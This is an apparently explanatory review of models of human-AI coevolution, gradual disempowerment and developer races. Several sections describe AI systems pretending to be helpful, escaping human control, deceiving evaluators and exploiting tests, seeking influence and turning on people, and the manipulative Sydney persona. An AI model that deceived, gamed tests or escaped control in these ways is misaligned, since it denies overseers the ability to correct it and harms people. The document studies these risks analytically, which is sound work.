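Müller and colleagues warn in their paper's full title of a "major transition" in evolution, a term from Szathmáry's earlier work with the biologist John Maynard Smith. In such a transition, units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole, as when single cells gave rise to animals. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that past transitions could easily not have happened and that there might be no more. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues see early signs of another in teams of agents that work as one unit, but acknowledge that AI still relies on people to maintain it. Szathmáry fears that evolving AI would replace or dominate people.

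In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Hochberg, also evolutionary biologists, argue that humans and AI could come to depend on each other so heavily that selection acts on the two as a unit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient merger of two microbes that led to complex cells, but calls the idea speculative.

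For selection to act on human–AI pairs, children must inherit the pairing in some form. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggested that this requires only copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. If a family's AI helped its members raise more children, and those children received copies of it, the family's descendants and the copies of its AI would both become more common. Rainey argued that cultural practices could impose this arrangement, so it would not have to evolve biologically.

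Today, however, people change AI systems often and use the same ones as their neighbours, so families do not have distinct AIs to pass on. Selection would also be only as fast as human generations. A variant with a 5% advantage would take 94 generations to spread from 1% to half of a population, or about 2,350 years at 25 years per generation.

Dependence could grow much faster than that. People might come to rely on AI for work, medicine and childcare within a single lifetime, without any natural selection. According to a remark published by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That stability does not always benefit the parts. For example, the cells in a human body cannot leave it, and many die on schedule because this helps the body. People who had become parts of a larger unit might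 be safe from any AI rebellion but have little control over society's direction.

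## A model of when selection favours AI that helps people

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because machines would depend on people for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, tested this idea with the kind of formal model that Cowen had wanted in place of Hendrycks's verbal argument. They found that dependence can make natural selection favour AI that helps people, but only if people can tell which AIs help them and AI cannot easily manage without people.

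### Helping as insurance

In the model, an AI lineage consists of many copies with the same inherited tendency to help people. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a copy either uses all its resources to produce more copies or spends a share *c* of its resources on a service to people, such as public health. Lo and Zhao call a copy that provides the service "aligned", but "helpful" is clearer because the model covers only what an AI does, not its aims.

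Copies in a lineage share trained parameters, data and hardware, so a single failure can disable all of them. Such a failure occurs with probability *p* in each generation. Copies then return only if people restore them or the lineage restores itself. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately people direct their help.

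Helping therefore works like insurance, with a small cost in every ordinary generation and a benefit after a failure. Suppose that helping costs 5%, people always recognise helpful copies, and no lineage can restore itself. After 50 generations with one failure, four lineages of equal starting size compare as follows:

| Copies that help | Growth lost in ordinary generations | Copies that people restore | Final size (largest = 100) |
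|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | 0 |
| 10% | 22% | 10% | 53 |
| 40% | 63% | 40% | 100 |
| All | 92% | All | 54 |

A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure wipes it out. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If every copy always chooses the task, the lineage disappears the first time its environment rewards following the rule.

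If a share *f* of copies help, the part of long-run growth that depends on *f* is *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*). This is largest when *f* = *p*/*c* = 0.02/0.05 = 40%, which is the best share in the table.

### The formula and a worked example

With less accurate people and some self-restoration, but no extra rewards for helpful AI, selection favours the share

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*_A/*h*_H)/(2*s* − 1).

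Here *h*_A is a lineage's capacity to restore its own copies, and *h*_H is people's capacity to restore them. The formula applies when *s* is above one half. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. Lo and Zhao name its three terms:

- **Hedge**, *p*/*c*, is the value of helping as insurance. It rises when failures are common and falls when helping is expensive.
- **Leakage** is the reduction that occurs because people restore some unhelpful copies by mistake.
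- **Substitution** is the reduction that occurs because a lineage can restore copies without people.

Lo and Zhao use a 2% chance of failure in several of their illustrations. With that value and an invented cost of 5%, the formula gives:

| Accuracy *s* | Self-restoration, *h*_A/*h*_H | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
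| 90% | 0 | 40% | 12% | 0% | 28% |
| 90% | 0.20 | 40% | 12% | 25% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.23 | 40% | 12% | 28% | 0% |

At 90% accuracy, a lineage stops gaining from helping people once it can do just under a quarter as much restoration as they can. Below about 78% accuracy, selection does not favour helping at all, even if AI depends entirely on people for restoration.

The advantage is also small. At 90% accuracy without self-restoration, the best lineage grows about 1% faster per generation than one that never helps. If the best lineage started with 1% of all copies and the unhelpful lineage had the rest, it would need about 470 generations on average to equal the other in number, which is nearly 120 years even if each generation lasts only three months.

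### Rewards in ordinary times

People can also reward helpful AI when nothing has failed, by giving it money, data or computing power. In the model, this reward is a share *B* of a copy's normal growth. If (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. If accuracy (*s*) is 90% and helping slows a copy's growth by 5% (*c*), a reward of 6.25% would be enough.

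This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's rewards in place of kinship. Accurate rewards could therefore give an AI a reason to help people even though it is not related to them. However, making people richer in general would not help an AI lineage compete, since its rivals would gain just as much from richer people's support.

Customers already pay for AI they find useful, so rewards may matter more in practice than repairs after rare disasters. But if customers cannot tell good work from flattery, their accuracy may be too low for the result to hold.

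### How the advantage can disappear

A lineage that could spend growth on its own backup systems would have another form of insurance. In the worked example at 90% accuracy, each unit of growth spent on helping yields 16 times *h*_H in extra restoration. If backup systems yielded more than that per unit, selection would favour spending on them instead of on helping. The switch would be abrupt, because selection would not favour a mixture.

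Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose a lineage starts with a twentieth of people's restoration capacity, and the number of AI copies grows fivefold while people's total capacity to repair them stays the same. The ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.25, enough to eliminate help in the worked example. This problem arises when repairs need scarce chips or technicians, but a software repair that works for every copy would avoid it.

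Careful checking by people can disappear too. Lo and Zhao assume that checking which AIs help puts people at a disadvantage, while the benefits may reach people who never check. If everyone benefits equally, careful people have fewer descendants than the rest, and checking dies out. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only once enough people do it. In the worked example, if careful people are right 90% of the time and everyone else guesses, more than about 69% of people must be careful before selection favours any help from AI.

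It is strange to treat checking AI as a trait that children inherit from their parents. A government could tax everyone and pay inspectors, as governments do for other public goods. The incentive problem exists even without inheritance, though, because a company that pays the full cost of careful checks shares the benefit with its competitors.

### When some help is too little

Selection may favour some helpful AI activity, but too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, unhelpful activity lowers it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If the benefit and harm are equally strong and AI's influence can grow without limit, more than half of AI activity must be helpful for people to survive. In the worked example, restoration alone never supports more than 40% helpful activity. If helpful activity does twice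 as much good as unhelpful activity does harm, a third of AI activity being helpful is enough, but people then need about 94% accuracy.

In this part of the model, people go extinct if AI helps them too little and can outgrow them without their assistance. An AI population that cannot repair itself at all cannot drive people to extinction, because fewer people would make fewer repairs, and failures would then shrink the AI population.

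When AI can restore itself, the result can depend on luck. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could do more restoration, which made helping people more valuable to AI. All runs started from identical conditions, and helpfulness passed the required level within ten human generations in 52% of them. Early failures could improve people's chances by slowing AI growth while the human population was still increasing.

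Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of parameter values, without rewards or self-restoration. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of them. That share rose to 36.4% when they added a reward of 20%. This is evidence that rewards make a large difference, but the figures are not probabilities of human survival, because Lo and Zhao chose the parameter ranges for illustration.

### Penalties and the end of control

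As long as people control AI reproduction, they can also stop AIs they judge unhelpful from spreading. Lo and Zhao compared four types of AI in an example where helping lowers growth by 10%, pretending to help lowers it by 15% and escaping human control lowers it by 20%. In this example, people misjudge helpful and openly unhelpful AIs 10% of the time. The table gives each type's growth relative to an unhelpful AI that faces no penalty.

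| Penalty | Openly unhelpful | Helpful | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helpful AI grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty does not offset the growth that AIs give up by helping. A stronger one does too much damage to the helpful AIs that people punish by mistake, while AIs that pretend to be helpful, or that escape, avoid it altogether. This upper limit would disappear if people never punished helpful AIs by mistake, so judging AIs more accurately can help where a harsher penalty would not.

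People might lose control when AI becomes able to spread without permission, as in the ecosystem scenario. If people then restored AIs regardless of behaviour, an AI that helped would make fewer copies of itself and gain nothing in return. If helping reduced copies by 5% per AI generation, the ratio of always-helpful to never-helpful copies would fall to about 8% of its original value over the 50 AI generations in one human generation.

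If people still favour helpful AIs, the decline can be much slower and so easy to miss. In three simulated cases, the share of helpful AIs averaged at least 87% over the first human generation after control ended, although selection eventually brought it down to 48%, 38% and 20%. The median time to get close to these values ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. Decades of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that it would last.

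### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula assumes that copies in a lineage decide independently whether to help. But copies of one model might all behave alike, since they share parameters. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either full help or none. In the worked example without self-restoration, it favours full help only when accuracy is above about 92.5%. At 90% accuracy, the favoured share would therefore be zero, compared with 28% when copies decide independently.

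Another assumption is that a lineage's tendency to help never changes. In the companion paper *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) let lineages learn and pass on what they learn. If learning closed a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation, 90% of the gap would close in 22 generations, even if no copy had started with that behaviour. Learning could make AI helpful far sooner than selection among fixed types, but it could also end the help sooner once AI no longer needed people. If the evaluator has the wrong target, trying more variants only makes AI reach the wrong behaviour faster, even as its measured performance improves.

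The threshold for human survival is probably the weakest part of the model. Lo and Zhao assume how AI affects human population growth instead of deriving it from wages, food or resources, and people in rich countries do not have more children when they get richer. The formula for the helpful share that selection favours does not depend on this assumption.

The model also leaves out developers' ability to look ahead. They could withdraw a harmful AI before it spreads or pay for accurate checks, although those racing their rivals may do neither. Foresight could also make matters worse, because sensible developers build systems that recover automatically from failures. In the model, automatic recovery counts as self-restoration if it ignores how an AI has behaved, so ordinary reliability engineering could remove the incentive to help people.

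Finally, AIs in the model help only because helping brings them more copies. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) calls this exchange mutualism, as opposed to care mutualism, which exists only because the AI values people's welfare. An AI that cared about people might keep helping after it could restore itself. But if helping still meant fewer copies, AIs that did not care would make up a growing share of the population.

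### AIs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumptions. People keep control of computing power, and the amount they give an AI's descendants determines that AI's fitness. The AIs design their own descendants, which may have little in common with them.

Fitness does not have to rise under these conditions, because nothing prevents each AI from designing a slightly worse successor. An AI's own success also matters less than its descendants' success. Suppose one AI doubles its numbers once but designs successors that only replace themselves, while another AI and all its descendants multiply by 1.5 in every generation. After ten generations, the first lineage has doubled and the second is about 58 times its original size.

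Harris found that fitness rises if every AI has at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing a "locked" copy that only ever makes copies of itself. Good designs then survive even if their other descendants are worse. If fitness also has an upper limit, almost the whole population eventually comes close to the highest fitness that its designs can reach.

That is good for people only if fitness measures what they want. Harris considered AIs that gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving human evaluators, with the two gains added together. Under the same conditions, selection drives both capability and deception to their maximum, because in this model deception does not make an AI less capable. The result might be different if deceiving evaluators took resources away from useful work.

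Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people, but he acknowledges that AIs could still exploit the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Objective tests also cover only what developers can define precisely, while Lo and Zhao's *s* depends on recognising whether an AI has really benefited people. Harris's model leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of existing systems, so it offers little insight into AIs that cooperate to influence their evaluators.

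### What data would settle the values

Nobody has good estimates of *p*, *c* or *s*. For *p*, Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that would have eliminated every copy if nobody had restored them. A brief outage does not count if the copies come back automatically, though measuring self-restoration would also be useful. Researchers could track major model families and record every failure that required a decision to restore them. Even 150 generations without such a failure would show only that *p* is below about 2%, with 95% confidence. With ten families and six-month generations, that would take seven and a half years.

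A developer could estimate *c* by randomly giving each customer one of two versions of a model, only one of which uses extra computing power to prevent harm to others. If that version's earnings paid for 5% fewer new copies than the other's, *c* would be 0.05. The developer would have to use the same generation length for *p* and *c*, because the favoured share depends on that length.

To estimate *s*, independent auditors would have to judge which AIs had benefited people, without knowing which ones companies had restored or funded. They would need to follow what happened to people over several years, since an AI that had fooled the company might fool the auditors too. Lo and Zhao separate mistakes in judging an AI from failures to act on the judgement. If a company misjudges 10% of AIs and acts on its judgement 95% of the time, *s* is 86%.

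## The argument from economic incentives to hand over decisions

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI stops helping people once it can repair itself without them. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about companies, governments and cultures. What they call gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, and no AI has to seek power for it to happen. They reason as follows:

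1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work, taxes, consent and attention.
2. AI that does the same things better or more cheaply removes this need.
3. Firms and states that keep people involved in decisions lose ground to those that do not.
4. When people lose influence over one system, they find it harder to correct the others.
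5. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, with no way back.

The first claim is easy to overstate. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy issues in the United States from 1981 to 2002. They concluded that a majority generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests. If votes already count for so little, people have less influence to lose. But Americans became richer and lived longer in those years, which suggests that something besides voting kept institutions useful to them. Employers' need for workers is a plausible candidate, and the one that AI threatens most directly.

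### What governments need from their people

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and write and apply the law. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd must find soldiers willing to shoot people much like their own families. With autonomous weapons, the ruler would not need soldiers' consent, and could use AI surveillance to find the organisers before the crowd gathered.

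In *The intelligence curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this future to countries that live off natural resources. Governments there can neglect their citizens because their money comes from those resources. Drago and Laine expect the powerful to lose their reason to invest in ordinary people once AI does the work. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff and then lay off more senior staff. Drago and Laine fear that today's power structures could become permanent, leaving everyone else no way to rise. Kulveit and colleagues focus less on who gains, and in their account even leaders may lose control.

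Evidence from oil states on this point is mixed. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s. Child deaths per thousand live births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

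Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI arrives, but less so for autocracies, because AI could remove the threat of revolt that helped people in Oman. Even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and army, so we can't tell from these cases what a government would do if it didn't need people at all.

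Governments in rich countries are still far from relying on AI for their revenue. In 2022, company taxes provided only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A large and lasting rise in that figure would be an early sign that governments depend less on their people.

### How competition removes people from decisions

Some of the pressure to use AI would exist even if it were no better than a person. Governments tax wages and regulate working conditions but impose few similar costs on AI. Suppose a worker would accept $50,000 a year, but taxes and contributions raise the employer's cost to $70,000. An AI that does the same job for $60,000 would replace her, even though she was willing to work for less.

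People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect to lose to AI, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Students who think AI will soon read medical scans, for example, have less reason to spend years becoming radiologists. Hospitals then have fewer people who can check the AI's work, so they rely on the AI more.

Oversight can weaken even if a company never decides to abandon it. If a company's AI makes 1,000 decisions a week and its staff can check 1,000, they can check every one. But if the number of decisions doubles every year, the AI will make 16,000 a week after four years, and the same staff can check only about 6% of them. That may be enough to catch common faults, since a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly reveal an error that affects one decision in a hundred. But if one decision among the 16,000 would be disastrous, the staff would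 probably miss it.

A company could hire more reviewers, but it would then be slower and more expensive than a rival that did not. To see how much this might matter, suppose that firms which need no human sign-off produce 5% of output and grow by 10% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. After *t* years, the share of output produced without sign-off is

0.05 × 1.10^*t* / (0.05 × 1.10^*t* + 0.95 × 1.03^*t*).

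The middle column of the table gives the results. The last column adds the assumption that each year, firms producing 2% of the output still under human sign-off drop it and then grow as fast as the other firms without sign-off.

| Years | Share without sign-off if no firm switches | Share if 2% of the rest switches each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 9% | 30% |
| 20 | 16% | 57% |
| 30 | 27% | 78% |
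| 50 | 58% | 95% |

Faster growth alone takes about 45 years to bring the sector to half of output, which would give governments plenty of time to respond. If existing firms also switch, it takes less than 18 years. In this example, how fast existing firms switch matters more than how fast new ones grow. Nobody in the example loses money. After 50 years, the part of the economy that kept human sign-off is more than four times its original size in the middle column, and in both columns if we include the output of firms that switched.

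### Production without human direction

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes where such a sector might lead in three versions of the same story. In one, companies automate their managers first and their engineers later. In another, they start with the engineers. In the third, banks automate too, and countries with loose regulations attract the fastest-growing companies until stricter countries give in. In every version, automated companies end up trading mostly with one another in a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

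Critch compares this process to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who stops to look in a shop window soon catches up. Likewise, it does not matter much which company automates first, because competition pushes the others along. He shows that making one company or one AI system safe may not change the outcome. He thinks society would also have to reduce competitive pressure or find ways for companies to cooperate.

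The obvious objection is that companies have owners. If every AI faithfully served its shareholders, it could produce as efficiently as any rival and still pay them the profits. Supporting people would cost very little compared with what such companies earned. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year, while the other pays out 5% of its profits and grows by 9.5%. The second would take about 150 years to fall to half the size of the first, by which time it would be nearly a million times its original size. Cost competition alone is therefore a weak reason to expect companies to abandon people.

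Competition on speed is a better reason to hand over decisions. Suppose a company's board meets its AI chief executive every week to discuss what the company should do, while rival companies hold these meetings once a month and react faster. The AI warns that with fewer meetings, its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board cuts the meetings anyway. After several rounds of cuts, the AI is making choices the board would have rejected, although it has obeyed every instruction.

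Critics of Critch's story call this ordinary misalignment. They argue that an AI that keeps a board content while drifting away from what the board wants has failed at its job, and that better technical work would fix it. The strength of this objection depends largely on how long a useful check on the AI takes. Few boards would save much time by skipping a check that took an afternoon. But if it took months, companies that insisted on it might not survive, and better alignment research would help mainly by making checks quicker.

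### Getting what people measure

An AI can drift away from its owners' wishes because some aims are much easier to measure than others. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano points out that a police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether it has prevented crime. An AI used to reduce that count could try millions of strategies and keep those that work. At first this would probably make people safer, but later the best way to reduce it might be to discourage victims from reporting crimes.

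People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to work until the systems become too complicated for people to correct without AI. The AI they used for this would itself work towards something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they would be getting richer and reasonable observers could argue that AI-run companies were no worse than corporate lobbyists had always been.

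Christiano also warns that training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would behave well as long as doing so brought them more responsibility. During a war or a natural disaster, many of them might fail or turn on people at once, and people might be unable to recover. People could also lose control quietly, and a general might find this out when the automated army ignored an order.

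His post describes what he expects if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose influence even if each system follows the goals its users give it. Their claim is harder to defend. A police AI that silences victims follows its instructions in a narrow sense, but hardly anyone would say it does what the public wants.

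### Culture that no longer depends on people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, which they take to include beliefs and values as well as art and media. Ideas spread by being useful or by exploiting human weaknesses, and harmful ones can last for centuries. But an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear when their community failed, which limited the damage. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive even if it destroyed every human community that believed in it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on their paper, calls this a great point.

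They offer the small example of Sydney, a moody and manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting were enough to make even Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, and developers now usually adjust their products to keep it from appearing. The example shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one company's AI to another's through published text, but people did most of the spreading because they found it entertaining.

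A culture can also flourish while losing influence. The paper compares humanity's possible future with the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human art might do equally well in a world where AI mostly decides which ideas spread.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

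Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can have a harmful influence on the governments that might be expected to restrain them, and on the voters who might be expected to restrain those governments. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, and each favourable law would bring them more money to spend on influencing the next one.

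Solving the economic problem can also make the political one worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People would still have money to spend, but they would depend on the government for it, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. An official could threaten to stop the payments of anyone who protested.

The tobacco example also supports the other side, because governments eventually restricted advertising and smoking fell in many countries, although wealthy companies delayed these changes. The argument also requires that AI would weaken voters, workers and officials at about the same time, so that none of them would be strong enough to help the others. This is plausible if one technology can replace people in all these roles, but the conclusion then depends on AI spreading through very different institutions at similar speeds.

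### Shareholders and voters

Probably the most important reply is that people who lost their jobs could still own companies, directly or through pension funds, and could still vote, since neither requires a job. If everyone held shares in the whole economy, people would grow richer as it grew and could replace directors who ignored them.

Most people, however, do not own a share of the whole economy. Funds that track a stock market leave out companies that never sell shares to the public. In the example above, if no firms switched, a pension fund that owned 1% of the slower sector would own 0.95% of the whole economy at the start and about 0.42% after 50 years. Its members would be more than four times as rich but have less than half as much economic influence.

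Ownership would also be unequal. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that wealth will become increasingly concentrated once machines can replace labour, unless governments tax capital heavily. A person with no savings can earn wages today, but without them she would have nothing to invest and so would not benefit from high returns on shares.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge, who doubts that even people with large holdings would be safe. English landowners held most of the country's wealth when the Industrial Revolution began, and they still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were also human, and many landowners remained comfortable for generations. This history is much better evidence for a decline in relative influence than for poverty or extinction.

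Owners also need accurate information. Christiano imagines investors who try to change the world with their profits, surrounded by AI advisers that persuade them they have succeeded. Voters could face the same problem if AI wrote the laws, ran the services and reported on how well they worked. Voting would still matter in a crude way, because people can tell when they are cold or hungry without a report. But they would find it much harder to judge whether a 20-year plan served their interests.

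Some critics accept most of this argument but expect a small group of people to gain power instead of AI, which would match what Drago and Laine argue. This outcome also seems easier to explain, since someone would be choosing to keep control of the money and weapons. The two outcomes may look alike to ordinary people at first, but they differ later because human rulers can be frightened or persuaded and eventually die, while a system that nobody directs has no one in charge to persuade.

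### AI advisers that warn and bargain

Besides helping rival companies draft an agreement, obedient AI could warn people that they were losing control. A company's AI could tell the board that cutting another meeting would be a mistake, and a government's AI could predict that current policies would leave citizens powerless within 20 years. Most leaders do not want to lose power to machines, so they would have strong reasons to listen.

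An AI capable enough to run an economy should also be able to forecast what will happen to the people in it. This is a good reply to stories in which nobody notices a disaster coming. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept it, since they propose AI delegates that represent people's interests, along with better forecasting tools and bargaining methods. But they still warn that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

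Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that people would hand over more and more power even after solving alignment for each user and developer, and that they would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. But an AI aligned with its users would warn them if a decision was likely to kill them. The pessimistic view therefore needs an explanation of why people would ignore the warning or fail to agree on a response. The board in the earlier example ignored its AI because it feared its rivals more, but its members stood to lose only some control. They might have acted differently if they had expected to die.

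Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (February 2025) reports that thoughtful people often avoid the central argument, even when they take other dangers from AI seriously. This may be true, but people also avoid arguments they find vague. A forecast would be harder to avoid if it named the decisions people would hand over and explained why a truthful adviser could not prevent this.

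### Customers, courts and slow adoption

Removing people from decisions can be expensive. A hospital whose AI gives the wrong drug may face a lawsuit, and patients may choose a hospital where a doctor checks prescriptions. In the sector example, firms without sign-off would lose their whole advantage if accidents and lawsuits destroyed 6.4% of their business each year, roughly the same as one firm in sixteen failing, because 1.10 × 0.936 is about 1.03.

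Courts and customers respond mainly to harms they can see and trace to somebody. They would deal fairly well with a poisoned patient but badly with a slow decline in citizens' influence, because it injures no particular customer. In Critch's story, the automated companies sell people plentiful cheap goods, so anyone who sued them would struggle to show harm. Liability is therefore a strong reply in medicine and aviation but a weak one in lobbying, advertising or investment.

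In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology changes the economy only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it, which took decades with electricity. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, the example's assumption that 2% of output switches each year could be far too high. If no output switched, the sector without sign-off would produce only 16% of output after 20 years.

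Slow adoption gives people time to discover faults and write laws. It does not change the incentives, so it is a much stronger objection to the claim that control will soon be lost than to the claim that it will be lost eventually. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories before electric motors paid off, whereas a capable AI might help plan and carry out the reorganisation it required. The timing depends partly on whether AI can do this in ordinary businesses.

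### What measurements could reveal

Labour's share of income in the United States has long been stable, which is evidence against any claim that machines in general push people out of the economy. It is weaker evidence about AI, because earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A stable share may also give little warning that people are about to be displaced. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Workers in that model would be better off than ever a few years before they lost their bargaining power.

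Anthropic's index of the research its model leads measures handover more directly. The index rose steeply during 2026, which shows that one company can hand over a good deal of skilled work quickly. But people still supervised that work, and the index does not show whether they became less careful. It is also weak evidence about how fast a bank or a ministry would follow, because an AI company has more expertise and a stronger interest in using AI than almost any other employer.

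Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major business decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of national income, which statisticians do not separate from other income on capital. For governments, they propose tracking AI's role in courts and security forces and the complexity of laws. These measures would need careful interpretation. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers has handed over a decision, but it has lost little control if a manager can understand the choice and reverse it a week later. Recording how often managers overrule the AI, and what happens when they do, would be more informative than counting decisions.

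### Whether people could reverse it

Losing relative influence could cause people real hardship because the supply of some goods, such as land, is fixed. People who received 1% of an economy a thousand times larger than today's could buy plenty of manufactured goods. But if they and the AI-run companies spent the same fraction of their income on land, people could afford only about 1% of it. They could outbid the companies for more land by spending less on other things, or they could vote to reserve farmland for food if governments still responded to votes.

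The handover would become harder to reverse as people came to rely on the automated systems. In Critch's third version, some people ask their governments to shut the automated companies down, but the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. People would also lose skills, and a country that had trained no engineers for 30 years could not easily go back to human engineers.

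None of this makes the loss permanent by itself. Countries have rebuilt their industries after wars, and people could relearn old skills from books or from AI itself. The case for permanence is strongest if the security forces are automated too, because people could then neither withhold their labour nor threaten revolt. A country that automated its offices but kept human soldiers, judges and engineers would find it much easier to change course.

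Estimates of how likely this is rest mostly on judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate in which Critch gave a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain, and adds that some versions of disempowerment might look like a utopia, with people living happily in a society run by benevolent AI. Critch's dates require companies to automate whole supply chains, including mines, farms and power stations, within a few years. That is much faster than in the sector example, even in the version where firms keep switching. Extinction by 2050 would also require governments to let the damage continue after people began to run short of food and water.

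## Races between developers and whether they can be slowed

An AI developer that spends an extra month on safety tests gives its rivals a month to catch up. Developers may therefore all take less care than they would like, for the same reason that the two rival companies had to keep their AI running, but a developer's mistake could harm everyone.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. If μ is large, capability does much more to determine who wins than skimping on safety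 does.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.008. It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains overall, and its rival has the same reason to cut safety. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the first AI causes a disaster half the time. In general, teams that know nothing about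 capabilities stop at μ/(*en*), or at total safety if this exceeds 1.

With these safety cuts, each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen total safety. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to be safe, if each could trust the other to keep it.

With μ still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
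|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

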